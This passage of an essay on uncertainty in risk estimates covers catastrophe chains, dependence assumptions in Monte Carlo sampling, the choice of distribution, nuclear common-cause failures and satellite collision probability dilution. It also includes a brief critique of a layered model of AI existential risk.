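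The effect is general. If the same unknown probability p applies to two events, and they are otherwise unconnected, the probability that both happen is the mean of p². Dividing by the probability of the first event gives the probability of the second after the first has happened:

mean(p²) / mean(p) = mean(p) + variance(p) / mean(p)

More spread means a larger variance and so a larger revision. Howard applies this to nuclear power and finds that the failure of one plant in a group thought to be very safe can significantly raise the probability that another will fail. If two plants shared the six unknown step probabilities of the log-uniform chain, a catastrophe at the first would raise the probability of one at the second from 0.36% to 2.8%. If each step probability were known to be exactly 0.391, the second plant's probability would stay at 0.36%.

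A catastrophe that can happen only once leaves no second case to study, but people can still learn about the facts on which its steps depend. In Pearl's football example, a committee member confirms that the star will play, and a weather report makes a wet field more likely. Together, these raise the chance of a win from 53% to 56% and lower its standard deviation from 7.8 to 6.3 percentage points. Evidence can also increase the spread. In Pearl's coin example, there is a 20% chance that a gambler has loaded his coin, and he is equally likely to have favored heads or tails. Proof that he loaded it leaves the chance of heads at 50% but raises the standard deviation from 4.5 to 10 percentage points.

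The spread therefore matters to someone deciding whether to pay for research. At the dam, a trench across the fault would move the estimated risk from 4.35% to either 0.5% or 6%, and the owners might strengthen the dam at 6% but not at 0.5%. If the risk were known to be exactly 4.35%, the trench would be a waste of money. Howard adds that learning the definitive number can never be worth more than learning whether the event itself will happen.

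### Repeated exposure

Spread also matters when the same unknown risk applies repeatedly. Suppose the annual probability of a catastrophe is known to be 1%. The chance of avoiding it for 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the chance that it happens at least once is 63%. Now suppose the annual probability is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, and stays the same every year. The mean is still 1%, and so is the probability of a catastrophe in the first year. Over 100 years, there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero and a 50% chance that it is 87%, which averages to 43%.

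The difference arises because each safe year is evidence that the annual probability is 0%. After 100 safe years, the probability that it is 2% has fallen from 50% to about 12%, and the risk in the next year has fallen from 1% to 0.23%. An analyst who was certain that the annual probability is 1% would still put the next year's risk at 1%.

The total risk over n years is 1 − mean((1 − p)ⁿ). For two years this equals 2 × mean(p) − mean(p)² − variance(p), so for a given mean, a larger variance gives a smaller total risk. Over longer periods, the total risk also depends on the means of higher powers of p. Howard shows that the probability of any given number of events in n trials depends on the means of p, p², ..., pⁿ.

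This is consistent with the collapse to the mean, because "at least one catastrophe this century" is itself a single event, and its probability is the mean of its two possible values, 0% and 87%. The mistake is to average the annual risks and then compound that average over 100 years. The effect also depends on the annual risk being the same every year. If each year's risk were independently 0% or 2%, with equal chances, the risk over the century would be 63% again.

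### The dispute over higher-order probabilities

Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about whether probabilities of probabilities are needed. The idea is appealing because people trust some of their probabilities more than others. In Kyburg's example, someone is sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. They also give an 80% chance that a woman in a blue suit will choose a blue tie, but have less than 50% confidence in that figure. Kyburg reports that the statistician Leonard Savage admitted to feeling less sure of some probabilities than others, but thought the feeling useful only as a guide to revision. When people find that their probabilities are inconsistent, they give up the ones they feel unsure of.

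Skyrms argued that higher-order probabilities are essential for representing beliefs correctly. As Kyburg describes the case for them, they can capture psychological facts that first-order probabilities miss, and they help explain how beliefs change. Kyburg replies that a single joint distribution over the possible values of the probability and the events serves the same purposes without a second kind of probability. He concedes that keeping the two levels separate may sometimes make calculations easier.

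One objection to higher-order probabilities is that they seem to need further levels, since an analyst who is unsure of a probability may also be unsure of the distribution over it. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) argues that the levels must end either in an exact distribution, which is open to the same objection, or in something imprecise, which gives ranges again. Those ranges can be wide. In the six-step chain, if the steps are independent and the analyst would accept any distribution whose mean for each step lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the probability of catastrophe lies anywhere from 0.07% to 4.7%. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, accept the extra levels. They conjecture that if each level allows every possible probability function, the highest level approaches a uniform distribution over the original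 set as levels are added. Many defenders of intervals wanted to avoid that distribution.

Pearl goes further than Kyburg and argues that a good causal model already contains the second-order distribution. A model of how the star player, the field and the bonus affect the match also determines how uncertain the 53% is. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) states more formally that higher-order probabilities exist but follow entirely from the original model, as the probabilities of events conditional on certain other facts.

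The two sides agree on the mean and agree that the spread carries information. They differ mainly over where that information should come from, and Pearl's view requires more of an analyst. A log-uniform distribution from 0.1 to 1 doesn't identify any fact that would make a step more or less likely. Without such facts, the analyst can't tell whether one discovery would raise several step probabilities together, so they have no basis for treating the six uncertainties as independent.

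## Why independent sampling piles results up in the middle

Monte Carlo software usually treats its inputs as independent unless the analyst specifies otherwise. In 1996, Ferson noted that the leading packages did this, and complained that many analysts routinely assumed independence, often without saying so. In the six-step chain, dropping that assumption without changing any step's distribution can raise the chance of a risk above 10% from 1 in 720 to 1 in 6.

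### Adding up exponents

Each sampled step probability is 10 to the power −u, with u random between 0 and 1. Multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents, so the chain probability is 10 to the power −S, where

S = u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ + u₅ + u₆

S ranges from 0, where the catastrophe is certain, to 6, where its probability is one in a million. Each u averages 0.5, so S averages 3, which corresponds to a chain probability of 0.1%.

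Sums of independent random numbers bunch around their average. A single die shows a six as often as any other number, but six dice all show sixes only once in 46,656 throws on average. Only one combination gives a total of 36, while thousands give 21. The same effect causes *interior concentration*, the piling up of sampled chain probabilities well inside the interval bounds.

The effect gets stronger as the chain gets longer. Each u has a variance of 1/12, and the variances of independent numbers add, so for six steps S has a variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. The range of S grows in proportion to the number of steps, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. The standard deviation is 29% of the width of the range for one step, 12% for six steps, and 6% for 24.

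The figure of 1 in 720 comes from counting orderings. The chain probability is above 10% when S is below 1. The running totals u₁, u₁ + u₂, and so on up to S can only rise, and they all stay below 1 exactly when S does. Switching from the six random numbers to the six running totals preserves volume, because each total is the next random number shifted by the sum of the earlier ones. The chance that S is below 1 therefore equals the chance that six independent random numbers between 0 and 1 come out in increasing order. Six numbers have 6! = 720 possible orders, all equally likely, so the chance is 1/720.

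### One random number for all six steps

Now suppose the computer picks a single random number u in each draw and uses it for all six steps. Each step probability is still log-uniform between 0.1 and 1, but the six now rise and fall together, always at the same percentile, which is called *full positive dependence*. S is then 6u, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 6, so the chain probability is log-uniform between one in a million and 1.

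| Chain probability | Chance if the steps are independent | Chance under full positive dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | 0.14% | 16.7% |
| 1% to 10% | 7.9% | 16.7% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 41.9% | 16.7% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 41.9% | 16.7% |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 7.9% | 16.7% |
| 0.0001% to 0.001% | 0.14% | 16.7% |

The median is 0.1% whether the steps are independent or fully positively dependent, but the mean rises from 0.36% under independence to 7.2% under full dependence. With full dependence, the chain probability is the sixth power of a single log-uniform number, whose mean is (1 − 10⁻⁶)/(6 ln 10), or 7.2%. The increase comes from the positive covariances between the steps. For a one-off catastrophe, the mean is the probability that matters, so an analyst who had treated the steps as independent would have to raise the estimate from about 1 in 280 to about 1 in 14 if they were fully dependent.

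The top of the interval is unlikely even with full positive dependence. The chain probability then has a 5% chance of exceeding 50%, because the log-uniform distribution itself puts more weight on low values. With independent steps, that chance is one in a million.

### The limits over every possible dependence

Full positive dependence is an extreme assumption, but independence is only one of many alternatives. If the analyst keeps the six log-uniform distributions and assumes nothing about how the steps are related, the mean chain probability can be anywhere from 0.1% to 7.2%, and the chance that the chain probability is at least 10% can range from 0 to 1/3.

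The upper limit on the mean follows from a familiar inequality. The product of six positive numbers is never more than the average of their sixth powers:

x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ ≤ (x₁⁶ + x₂⁶ + x₃⁶ + x₄⁶ + x₅⁶ + x₆⁶)/6

If the x's are the step probabilities, the mean of the left side is the mean chain probability. Each term on the right involves only one step, so dependence between steps does not affect its mean. That mean is 7.2% for a log-uniform step, and the mean chain probability reaches this limit when the steps have full positive dependence.

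The lower limit follows from the shape of the graph of 10 to the power −S, which curves upward. The average height of such a curve is at least its height at the average value of S. Since S averages 3 under any dependence, the mean chain probability is at least 10⁻³, or 0.1%. The mean equals this limit when the steps offset one another in pairs, with u₂ always equal to 1 − u₁, u₄ to 1 − u₃ and u₆ to 1 − u₅. Each pair of step probabilities then multiplies to exactly 0.1, so the chain probability is 0.1% in every draw and the chance of reaching 10% is zero.

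To find the highest possible chance of reaching 10%, we can call the chance p and consider only the draws that reach 10%, which are a fraction p of the total. Among them, u₁ averages at least p/2, which is its average if they are the draws with the lowest values of u₁, from 0 to p. The same is true of the other five random numbers, so S averages at least 6 × p/2 = 3p. But the chain probability is at least 10% only if S is at most 1, so 3p can't exceed 1, and p can't exceed 1/3.

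The following arrangement reaches 1/3. In a third of the draws, all six random numbers lie between 0 and 1/3, and each of the three pairs adds up to 1/3, so S is 1 and the chain probability is 10%. In the other two-thirds, all six lie between 1/3 and 1, and each pair adds up to 4/3, so S is 4 and the chain probability is 0.01%. Across all draws, each random number is still spread evenly from 0 to 1, so every step keeps its log-uniform distribution.

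Mao, Wang and Wang (2018), in *Sums of Standard Uniform Random Variables*, credit the bound on p to a 1982 paper by Rüschendorf and prove a more general result, that the sum of three or more such random numbers can follow any distribution no more spread out than the one under full positive dependence. They measure spread by *convex order*, in which one distribution is at least as spread out as another if it gives at least as high an average for every function whose graph curves upward. Louart and Tan (2026), in *Universal concentration for sums under arbitrary dependence*, derive a similar bound for sums of many other kinds of random variable. They use the fact that the average of a total over its worst cases cannot be worse than the sum of each part's average over its own worst cases. Finance researchers call this property the subadditivity of expected shortfall, and the argument for 1/3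 relies on it too.

The dependence between steps that is worst at one threshold is not the worst at others. The arrangement that gives a 1/3 chance of a 10% risk never produces a risk above 10%, and its mean is 3.3%, less than half the mean under full positive dependence. *Sums of two dependent uniform random variables* (2026) gives an exact limit on this trade-off for two random numbers. For a chain of two log-uniform steps, the limit implies that the chance of a chain probability of at least 25% and the chance of one of at least 50% add up to no more than about 60%. Taken separately, the first chance can be as high as 60% and the second 30%.

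### Why varying a correlation misses the worst case

Analysts who doubt that the inputs are independent often rerun the simulation with different *correlation coefficients*, which are numbers between −1 and 1 that describe how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Ferson and Hajagos (2006), in *Varying correlation coefficients can underestimate uncertainty in probabilistic models*, warn that rerunning the simulation this way can't produce the full range of possible results, even if the analyst tries both −1 and 1.

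In the six-step chain, setting every correlation to +1 (full positive dependence) gives a 1/6 chance of a risk above 10%, which is half the worst-case chance of 1/3. The arrangement that reaches 1/3 has an average correlation of only 0.6 between the six random numbers. Standard software can also produce a correlation of 0.6, usually by drawing from linked bell curves, but the chance of a risk above 10% is then only about 9%.

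The two results differ because a correlation averages over the whole relationship between two quantities, while the chance of an extreme product depends on how the quantities behave near their extremes. A correlation coefficient can't specify the pattern in the worst case, where all six steps are fairly likely together in a third of the draws, but their highest values never coincide. As a result, the chain probability in those draws is no further above 10% than necessary.

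Zero correlation doesn't guarantee that independent sampling is safe either. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, took two whole numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 25, and calculated how much the distribution of their sum could vary. Adding the fact that the two numbers were uncorrelated reduced the uncertainty only slightly, and not at all at the extremes.

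The same can happen in the six-step chain. Suppose the steps have full positive dependence in one-sixth of the draws, and in each of the rest the computer pairs them at random and makes each pair compensate. The positive and negative relationships cancel, so the correlation between any two of the six random numbers is exactly zero. But the chance of a risk above 10% is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1 in 36, which is 20 times the figure for independent steps. So "uncorrelated" does not mean "independent", though people often use it that way. Sandberg and colleagues describe the uncertainties in a simple nine-factor example as uncorrelated and then sample them independently.

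Ferson gives an example with two quantities whose distributions are known precisely, one with a median of 2 and the other with a median of 5. If the two are sampled independently, their product exceeds 14 in 6.5% of cases. Without the assumption of independence, that figure could be anything from zero to 25%. Ferson asks what could justify the assumption here, apart from making the calculation easier.

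An analyst may reasonably give the worst cases very little weight, because no plausible mechanism would make six steps compensate in pairs within a particular third of the draws. But this is a judgement about how the steps are related, so the analyst should also consider more ordinary relationships between them.

### A small chance of a common cause

An ordinary way for the steps to be related is that they share a cause. For example, the same agency might be responsible for preventing all six steps, and nobody knows how competent it is. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that some common cause sets all six step probabilities at the same percentile, and a 90% chance that they are independent. The mean chain probability is then

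0.1 × 7.24% + 0.9 × 0.36% ≈ 1.04%

This is nearly three times the mean for independent steps, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the scenario the analyst considers only 10% likely. The chance of a risk above 10% rises from 0.14% to 1.8%. The median stays at 0.1%, and each step's own distribution is unchanged.

The correlation between any two of the random numbers is only 0.1 in this example. According to Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, some analysts think they can ignore correlations that small, an idea that goes back to a 1992 paper about estimating means. Ferson and colleagues reply that risk analysts usually care more about extreme results than about means, and dependence can change extreme results radically. When six steps are multiplied together, ignoring the correlation makes even the mean badly wrong.

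The 10% is invented, but leaving out a common cause amounts to setting its probability to zero. A 5% chance would nearly double the mean. To defend an answer of 0.36%, the analyst would need good reasons to think such a common cause is much less likely than 5%.

The analyst could also be wrong in the other direction, since some steps might become less likely when others become more likely. For instance, a serious early failure might make people more careful later. A 10% chance that the steps compensate perfectly in pairs lowers the mean only from 0.36% to 0.33%. Independence gives a mean close to the bottom of the possible range, so errors about dependence can raise it far more than they can lower it.

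### Splitting each step in two

Oddly, the answer from independent sampling also depends on how finely the analyst divides the chain. Suppose the analyst notices that each step consists of two parts. For example, "the regulator fails to act" could become "the regulator fails to notice the problem" and "having noticed it, the regulator does nothing". The analyst knows no more about the parts than about the original steps, so each part gets a range from 0.316, the square root of 0.1, to 1. Multiplying two such ranges gives the original range of 0.1 to 1, so the interval for the chain is still one in a million to 1.

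If the twelve parts are log-uniform and independent, the sampled distribution narrows. The median is still 0.1%, but the mean falls from 0.36% to 0.19%, and the chance of a risk above 10% falls from 1 in 720 to about 1 in 117,000. With 100 parts to each step, about 90% of the draws would lie between 0.08% and 0.13%, and as the number of parts grew further, the chain probability would settle at 0.1%. An analyst who started with only ranges would then appear to know the risk almost exactly.

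A Bayesian can reply that the two models represent different beliefs, so their different results are no paradox. In the original model, each step's probability has a 30% chance of being above 0.5. After the split, when the step's probability is the product of its two parts, that chance falls to 18%. The twelve-part model makes middling probabilities for each step more likely than extreme ones, and someone who believes that should expect a narrower range of results.

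An analyst could split each step in two and still keep the original belief. One way is to give the two parts full positive dependence. Another is to keep them independent but use different distributions, with the first part equally likely to be 0.316 or 1 and the second log-uniform from 0.316 to 1. In either case, their product is log-uniform from 0.1 to 1.

The reply is correct, so the probability calculus does not contradict itself. But an analyst who assumes log-uniform distributions and independence must explain why those assumptions hold for these six steps and not for twelve smaller ones or three larger ones. If the analyst chose six steps only for convenience, there is no such explanation, and a 160-fold change in the chance of a high risk reflects only how the analyst divided the steps. Interval propagation avoids this problem because the ends of the ranges multiply to the same bounds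 however the analyst divides the steps.

### Identical parts in a nuclear reactor

Nuclear engineers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Many reactor systems include a backup, so an accident requires two or more similar parts to fail. Each part fails too rarely for analysts to estimate its failure rate well from its own record, so they combine the data for all parts of the same type and assume that they share a single rate. Any error in that rate then affects every part. Engineers now call this *state-of-knowledge correlation*. Song and Kim (2023), in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation*, trace the idea to *Pitfalls in risk calculations*, a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan.

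If two valves share an uncertain probability q of failing and are otherwise independent, the probability that both fail is the mean of q². A simulation that draws a separate q for each valve gives the square of the mean of q, which is lower.

Analysts usually give q a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of q follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For n identical parts, the correct mean divided by the one from independent sampling is

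mean(qⁿ) / mean(q)ⁿ = exp(½n(n − 1)σ²)

The industry describes the spread of q by an *error factor*, the 95th percentile divided by the median, which equals exp(1.645σ). An error factor of 10 gives a σ of 1.4, and the formula then gives a ratio of about 7 for two parts. If the valves fail on average once in 1,000 demands, independent sampling gives a one-in-a-million chance of a double failure, but the correct chance is about seven in a million. With an error factor of 5, the ratio is 2.6.

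The ratio grows quickly with the number of parts. For three parts with an error factor of 10, it is about 360 with a lognormal distribution. Song and Kim compare the lognormal with a gamma distribution, another common choice for failure rates, that has the same mean and variance. For two parts, both distributions give the same ratio, because it depends only on the mean and variance. With more parts, the ratio also depends on the shape of the distribution, and for three parts the gamma gives only about 94. Song and Kim prove that the ratio is never smaller with the lognormal than with the gamma.

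When analysts know which parts share a failure rate, they can easily correct the problem by drawing that rate once in each round of the simulation and using the value for every part of the same type. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), guidance from a research institute for the electricity industry, describes this method. The American standard for reactor risk assessments requires analysts to account for the correlation when it is significant.

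For a whole plant, the correction is usually modest. EPRI found that it raised the estimated frequency of reactor core damage by less than 10% in several plant models. Many combinations of failures can damage the core, and most do not depend on several identical parts. Plants also collect data on their own equipment, which reduces the number of parts that share an estimate.

A catastrophe chain lacks both of these advantages. All the estimated risk comes from a single combination of six steps, so other combinations can't dilute an error about dependence. The steps are also different kinds of event, and no pooled data show which of them share an uncertainty, so the analyst has to infer this from the possible causes of each step.

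## How the choice of distribution changes the answer

Even if an analyst had good reason to treat the six uncertainties as independent, the answer would depend on the distribution chosen for each step. Replacing the log-uniform distribution on [0.1, 1] with a uniform one raises the mean chain probability from 0.36% to 2.8%.

If the six steps are independent, the mean chain probability is the mean step probability raised to the sixth power. A uniform distribution on [0.1, 1] has a mean of 0.55, and a log-uniform one has a mean of 0.39. The first mean is 1.4 times the second, but over six steps the ratio grows to almost eight.

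Another analyst might describe a step with probability p by the average number of attempts it takes, 1/p, and treat every average from 1 to 10 as equally likely. The step probability still ranges from 0.1 to 1, but the answer is far lower.

| What the analyst treats as equally likely | Mean step probability | Mean chain probability | Chance that the chain probability is above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
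| Equal differences in probability (uniform) | 0.55 | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| Equal ratios of probability (log-uniform) | 0.39 | 0.36% | 0.14% |
| Equal differences in the average number of attempts | 0.26 | 0.028% | 0.0003% |

The probabilities of catastrophe in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 100, though all three analysts agree on the limits and on independence. For a one-off catastrophe, only the mean of each distribution affects the answer, so a bell curve centred on 0.55 would give the same 2.8% as the uniform distribution. But a distribution on [0.1, 1] can have any mean from 0.1 to 1, so an analyst who is free to choose the distribution can get any answer from one in a million to 1, which is the entire original interval.

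### Looking for a neutral shape

An analyst who knows only the limits needs a reason to prefer one shape to another. The usual starting point is the principle of insufficient reason, now often called the *principle of indifference*. It gives one answer for a die because the problem specifies six possible outcomes. A continuous range has no predefined list of possibilities, so the principle supports all three rows of the table equally well.

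Maximum entropy extends the principle to cases where the analyst knows something, and uses entropy to measure how spread out a distribution is. For a list of possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

It is highest when all the probabilities are equal. For a continuous quantity x with probability density f(x), the formula becomes

−∫ f(x) ln[f(x)/m(x)] dx

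where m(x) is a reference density that the analyst has to choose first. If the limits are the only known facts, the distribution with the highest entropy is m(x) itself, cut off at the limits. A constant m(x) leads to the uniform distribution, and an m(x) proportional to 1/x leads to the log-uniform one. So the choice between 2.8% and 0.36% goes into the method as an input.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who developed maximum entropy, tried to derive the reference density from symmetry. Suppose two people know only that a length is positive, and one works in metres and the other in feet. Jaynes argued that they face the same problem and should use the same density f. Changing the unit multiplies every length by some constant a, so their answers agree only if f(x) = a × f(ax) for every a. Setting x to 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a, so the density must be proportional to 1/x, which makes it log-uniform.

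The premise that rescaling leaves the problem unchanged fails for a step probability. Doubling a length of 0.7 metres gives another length, but doubling a probability of 0.7 gives 1.4, which is not a probability. A probability has no unit, and its upper limit of 1 always means certainty.

Jaynes's argument works better when all the plausible values are tiny. An annual risk of 1 in 10,000 is about 1 in 1,000 per decade, so switching from years to decades multiplies the risk by about 10, almost like a change of unit. An annual risk of 50% only about doubles, to 99.9% per decade, because a probability cannot exceed 1. This cap matters throughout the range from 0.1 to 1.

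For an unknown probability p between 0 and 1, Jaynes derived a different distribution, which is uniform in the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). It uses the logarithm because new evidence multiplies a person's odds by some factor, much as a change of unit multiplies a length. This distribution cannot be normalized on [0.1, 1], because a probability of 1 has infinite odds. With an upper limit of 0.99, the mean chain probability is 8.5%. It rises to 17% with a limit of 0.999 and 39% with a limit of 0.999999, and it approaches 100% as the limit approaches 1.

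### An event and its negation

Log-uniform distributions also treat an event differently from its negation. Suppose a step has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability that it does not happen then also lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so the limits give no reason to apply the distribution to one probability rather than the other.

A log-uniform distribution from 0.1 to 0.9 over the probability that a step happens has a mean of 0.8/ln 9, or 0.364. Six independent steps then have a mean chain probability of 0.23%. If the analyst instead puts the same distribution over the probability that a step fails to happen, each step has a mean probability of 0.636, and the mean chain probability is 6.6%, or 28 times as high. Interval propagation gives a range from one in a million to 53% in both cases.

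This could easily happen by accident. Many steps in a catastrophe chain are safeguard failures. An analyst who lists accidents would naturally put the distribution over the chance that each safeguard fails, while one who lists protections would put it over the chance that each safeguard works. Neither choice would look like an assumption about the size of the risk.

An analyst could avoid the problem by requiring a distribution that treats an event and its negation alike, but only if each step has just two possibilities. On [0.1, 0.9], any such distribution has a mean of 0.5, which gives a six-step chain a probability of 1.6%. But a regulator might ban a dangerous activity, restrict it or ignore it. An analyst who treats "ignores it" and "does not ignore it" alike would give "ignores it" a probability of 1/2, while one who treats all three responses alike would give it 1/3. Over six such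 steps, the chain probability is 1.6% for the first analyst and 0.14% for the second.

### Indifference about surviving AI

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, finds the same problem in a risk model published by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. In their model, humanity survives advanced AI if any one of four layers of protection holds. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the model is a chain of four steps.

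Someone with no view about any layer might give each a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The probability of destruction is then 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Grossi notes that some methods of detecting and disabling dangerous AI would themselves rely on AI with good goals, and these cannot work once the third layer has failed. If the last layer's 50% chance of success is split evenly between methods that rely on such AI and methods that do not, only 25% remains. The layer then has a 75% chance of failing, and the probability of destruction rises to 9.4%. It rises to 10.4% if the 50% is split evenly among three groups, the third being methods that depend on a ban that has also failed by then.

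Protections that nobody has thought of would instead lower the probability of destruction. Adding one such layer, with a 50% chance of failing, halves the original answer to 3.1%. Adding four such layers would reduce the original answer to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for assigning a number, or even a range, to the unknown protections, so the probability of destruction probably makes sense only under some assumption about them.

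One objection to the upward revisions is that the original 50% for the last layer was already supposed to describe what happens after the third layer has failed. An analyst who was indifferent about the methods remaining at that point would answer 50% again. The downward revisions don't have this weakness, because they follow from the length of the list alone. Under indifference, each added layer halves the risk, so whoever can imagine the most protections reports the lowest risk, even without knowing whether any of them would work. An analyst who used an interval could give each unknown layer a failure probability anywhere from 0 to 1, which would lower the bottom of the chain's range to zero and leave the top unchanged.

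### A lower floor gives a lower risk

With a log-uniform distribution, an analyst can lower the estimated risk just by admitting more ignorance. If the distribution runs from a floor a to 1, its mean is (1 − a)/ln(1/a). If an analyst decides that a floor of 0.1 was too confident and lowers it, the mean falls.

| Floor for each step | Mean step probability | Mean chain probability for six independent steps | Chance that a step probability is below 0.1 |
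|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39% | 1 in 280 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 21% | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 14% | 1 in 110,000 | 67% |
| One in a million | 7% | 1 in 7 million | 83% |

The estimated risk falls by a factor of about 25,000, although the analyst has learned nothing about any step and still allows every step to have a probability of 1. The mean approaches zero as the floor does, but the floor cannot be zero, because the log-uniform distribution's total probability would then be infinite.

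A Bayesian would answer that the analyst in the last row is not expressing ignorance, because the low floor implies an 83% chance that the step probability is below 0.1 (last column). An analyst who believes this ought to think the catastrophe unlikely, and should otherwise use another distribution.

For example, an analyst might keep the original distribution but add a 10% chance that the step probability is below 0.1. The mean for the step would then be at least 35%, however low the added values were, and the mean for the chain would be at least 0.19%. Extending the original distribution's lower bound to one in a million instead would make the mean for the chain more than 10,000 times smaller than 0.19%.

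This answer is correct, but it means that anyone who uses a wide log-uniform range needs evidence that low values are likely. A floor of one in a million in an interval means only that the analyst can't rule out a value that low, whereas the same floor in a log-uniform distribution is a strong claim that low values are likely. Analysts often choose a floor only because they can't rule it out, and then calculate as if low values were likely.

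### Safer satellites from worse data

Satellite operators face a similar effect when they assess a satellite's close approach to another object in orbit. They predict how far apart the two will pass, estimate the error in that prediction and calculate a collision probability. A common rule is to consider an avoiding manoeuvre if the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000.

Let R be the combined radius of the two objects, d the predicted distance between them at their closest, and σ the standard deviation of the prediction error in each direction. When R is small compared with σ, the usual calculation gives a collision probability of roughly

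(R²/2σ²) × exp(−d²/2σ²)

Suppose the combined radius is 10 metres and the predicted miss distance is 100 metres. Only the tracking quality changes in the following table.

| Standard deviation of the prediction error | Calculated collision probability |
|---|---|
| 20 m | about 1 in a million |
| 50 m | 1 in 370 |
| 100 m | 1 in 330 |
| 500 m | 1 in 5,100 |
| 1,000 m | 1 in 20,000 |

With an error of 20 metres, the objects will almost certainly miss each other. As the error grows, a collision becomes harder to rule out and its probability rises. But beyond a certain point the probability falls again, because the object could be almost anywhere in a large area and only a tiny part of that area is dangerous. Engineers call this fall *probability dilution*. At an error of 1,000 metres, the formula gives 1 in 20,000 even if the best prediction is a direct hit, so the operator would dismiss the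 encounter. Once the error is more than about 71 times the combined radius, the calculated probability cannot exceed 1 in 10,000, whatever the prediction.

Balch, Martin and Ferson showed in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2019) that the calculated probability of a miss tends to rise as tracking data get noisier, even when the two objects are on a collision course.

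Engineers at NASA and elsewhere have since found similar failures. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,000 predictions of a direct hit with a combined radius of 10 metres and an error of 100 metres. In 2% of them, the calculated probability was below 1 in 10,000. An operator who used that figure as a threshold, and assumed a 1 in 10,000 risk of dismissing a real collision, would underestimate that risk by a factor of 200. *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* (Morris, Hejduk and Newman, 2025) used tracking records from 2021 to 2024 for three real satellites. If an object had been about to hit one of them, the same threshold would have given a warning one day ahead in an average of 71% of cases for the first satellite, 70% for the second and 39% for the third.

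### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that dilution is one case of a general problem they call *false confidence*. Their theorem concerns an unknown quantity θ, such as the true position of an object, and data X whose probabilities depend on θ. A statistical method turns each possible set of data into a probability distribution for θ with a bounded density, so no single point has positive probability. The theorem is as follows.

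For any true value of θ, any α between 0 and 1 and any p between 0 and 1, there is a set A of possible values, of non-zero size, that does not contain the true value and for which

P(the method gives A a probability of at least 1 − α) ≥ p

P here is a frequency over repeated datasets. With α = 0.01 and p = 0.99, for instance, there is always some false claim to which the method assigns at least 99% confidence in at least 99% of datasets.

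To prove this, let A be every possible value except those in a small region around the true one. Because the density is bounded, the region's probability approaches zero as the region shrinks. A small enough region therefore has probability below α in at least a fraction p of datasets, and in those datasets A has probability above 1 − α.

This makes the theorem sound weaker than its name suggests. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* compares the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would reasonably have been almost certain that the bullet would land outside that circle. The satellite case is more troubling because operators care about the false claim, which is that the objects will miss each other.

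The theorem covers every method whose probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1. If poor data make such a method assign a low probability to a collision, it must assign a high probability to safety. Balch and colleagues propose a stricter standard: a method may give any particular false claim a confidence of 1 − α or more in at most a fraction α of datasets. Confidence regions meet this standard. An operator could draw a region around each object that contains its true position in 99.5% of repeated trackings, and manoeuvre whenever the two regions overlap. If a collision is coming and the regions do not overlap, at least one region must have missed its object, which happens at most 1% of the time. This guarantee holds however poor the tracking is, because worse data produce larger regions and more manoeuvres.

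### Replies from statisticians and operators

In the published comment *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) reproduced the effect in a simpler model. They attributed it to combining a vague starting distribution for the object's position with a question about distance, which is a nonlinear function of position. Their alternative is a *confidence distribution*, which analysts construct so that its 95th percentile exceeds the true value in 95% of datasets, and likewise for every other percentile. In one example, two objects with a combined radius of 2 are on course to collide, but the predicted distance between them is 5. The Bayesian calculation gives a collision a probability of about 5%, while the confidence distribution gives it 22%.

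Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) replied in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that this only works for one-sided claims, such as "the distance is less than 2". If the true distance is 2, a confidence distribution tends to give high confidence to the false claim that it is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. They concede that operators only need the one-sided claim. They also concede that the theorem proves only that some claims are affected, and that nobody yet has a precise account of which ones.

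Other statisticians trace the problem to the starting distribution. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, notes that the usual collision probability is what Bayes' theorem gives when every position is equally likely at the start. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, explain that an analyst who starts this way believes the object will pass infinitely far away, because on an infinite plane the area inside any circle is negligible compared with the area outside. They see no paradox in dilution, since estimates naturally behave this way when the data are noisy. But they show that the estimate tends to be too low, because random errors usually make the predicted distance larger than the true one.

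That starting distribution is the counterpart, in the satellite problem, of a log-uniform distribution with its floor at zero. Morris and colleagues write that indifference, or having no reason to favour one position over another, does not mean that all positions are equally frequent, and that other "uninformative" starting distributions would give different collision probabilities.

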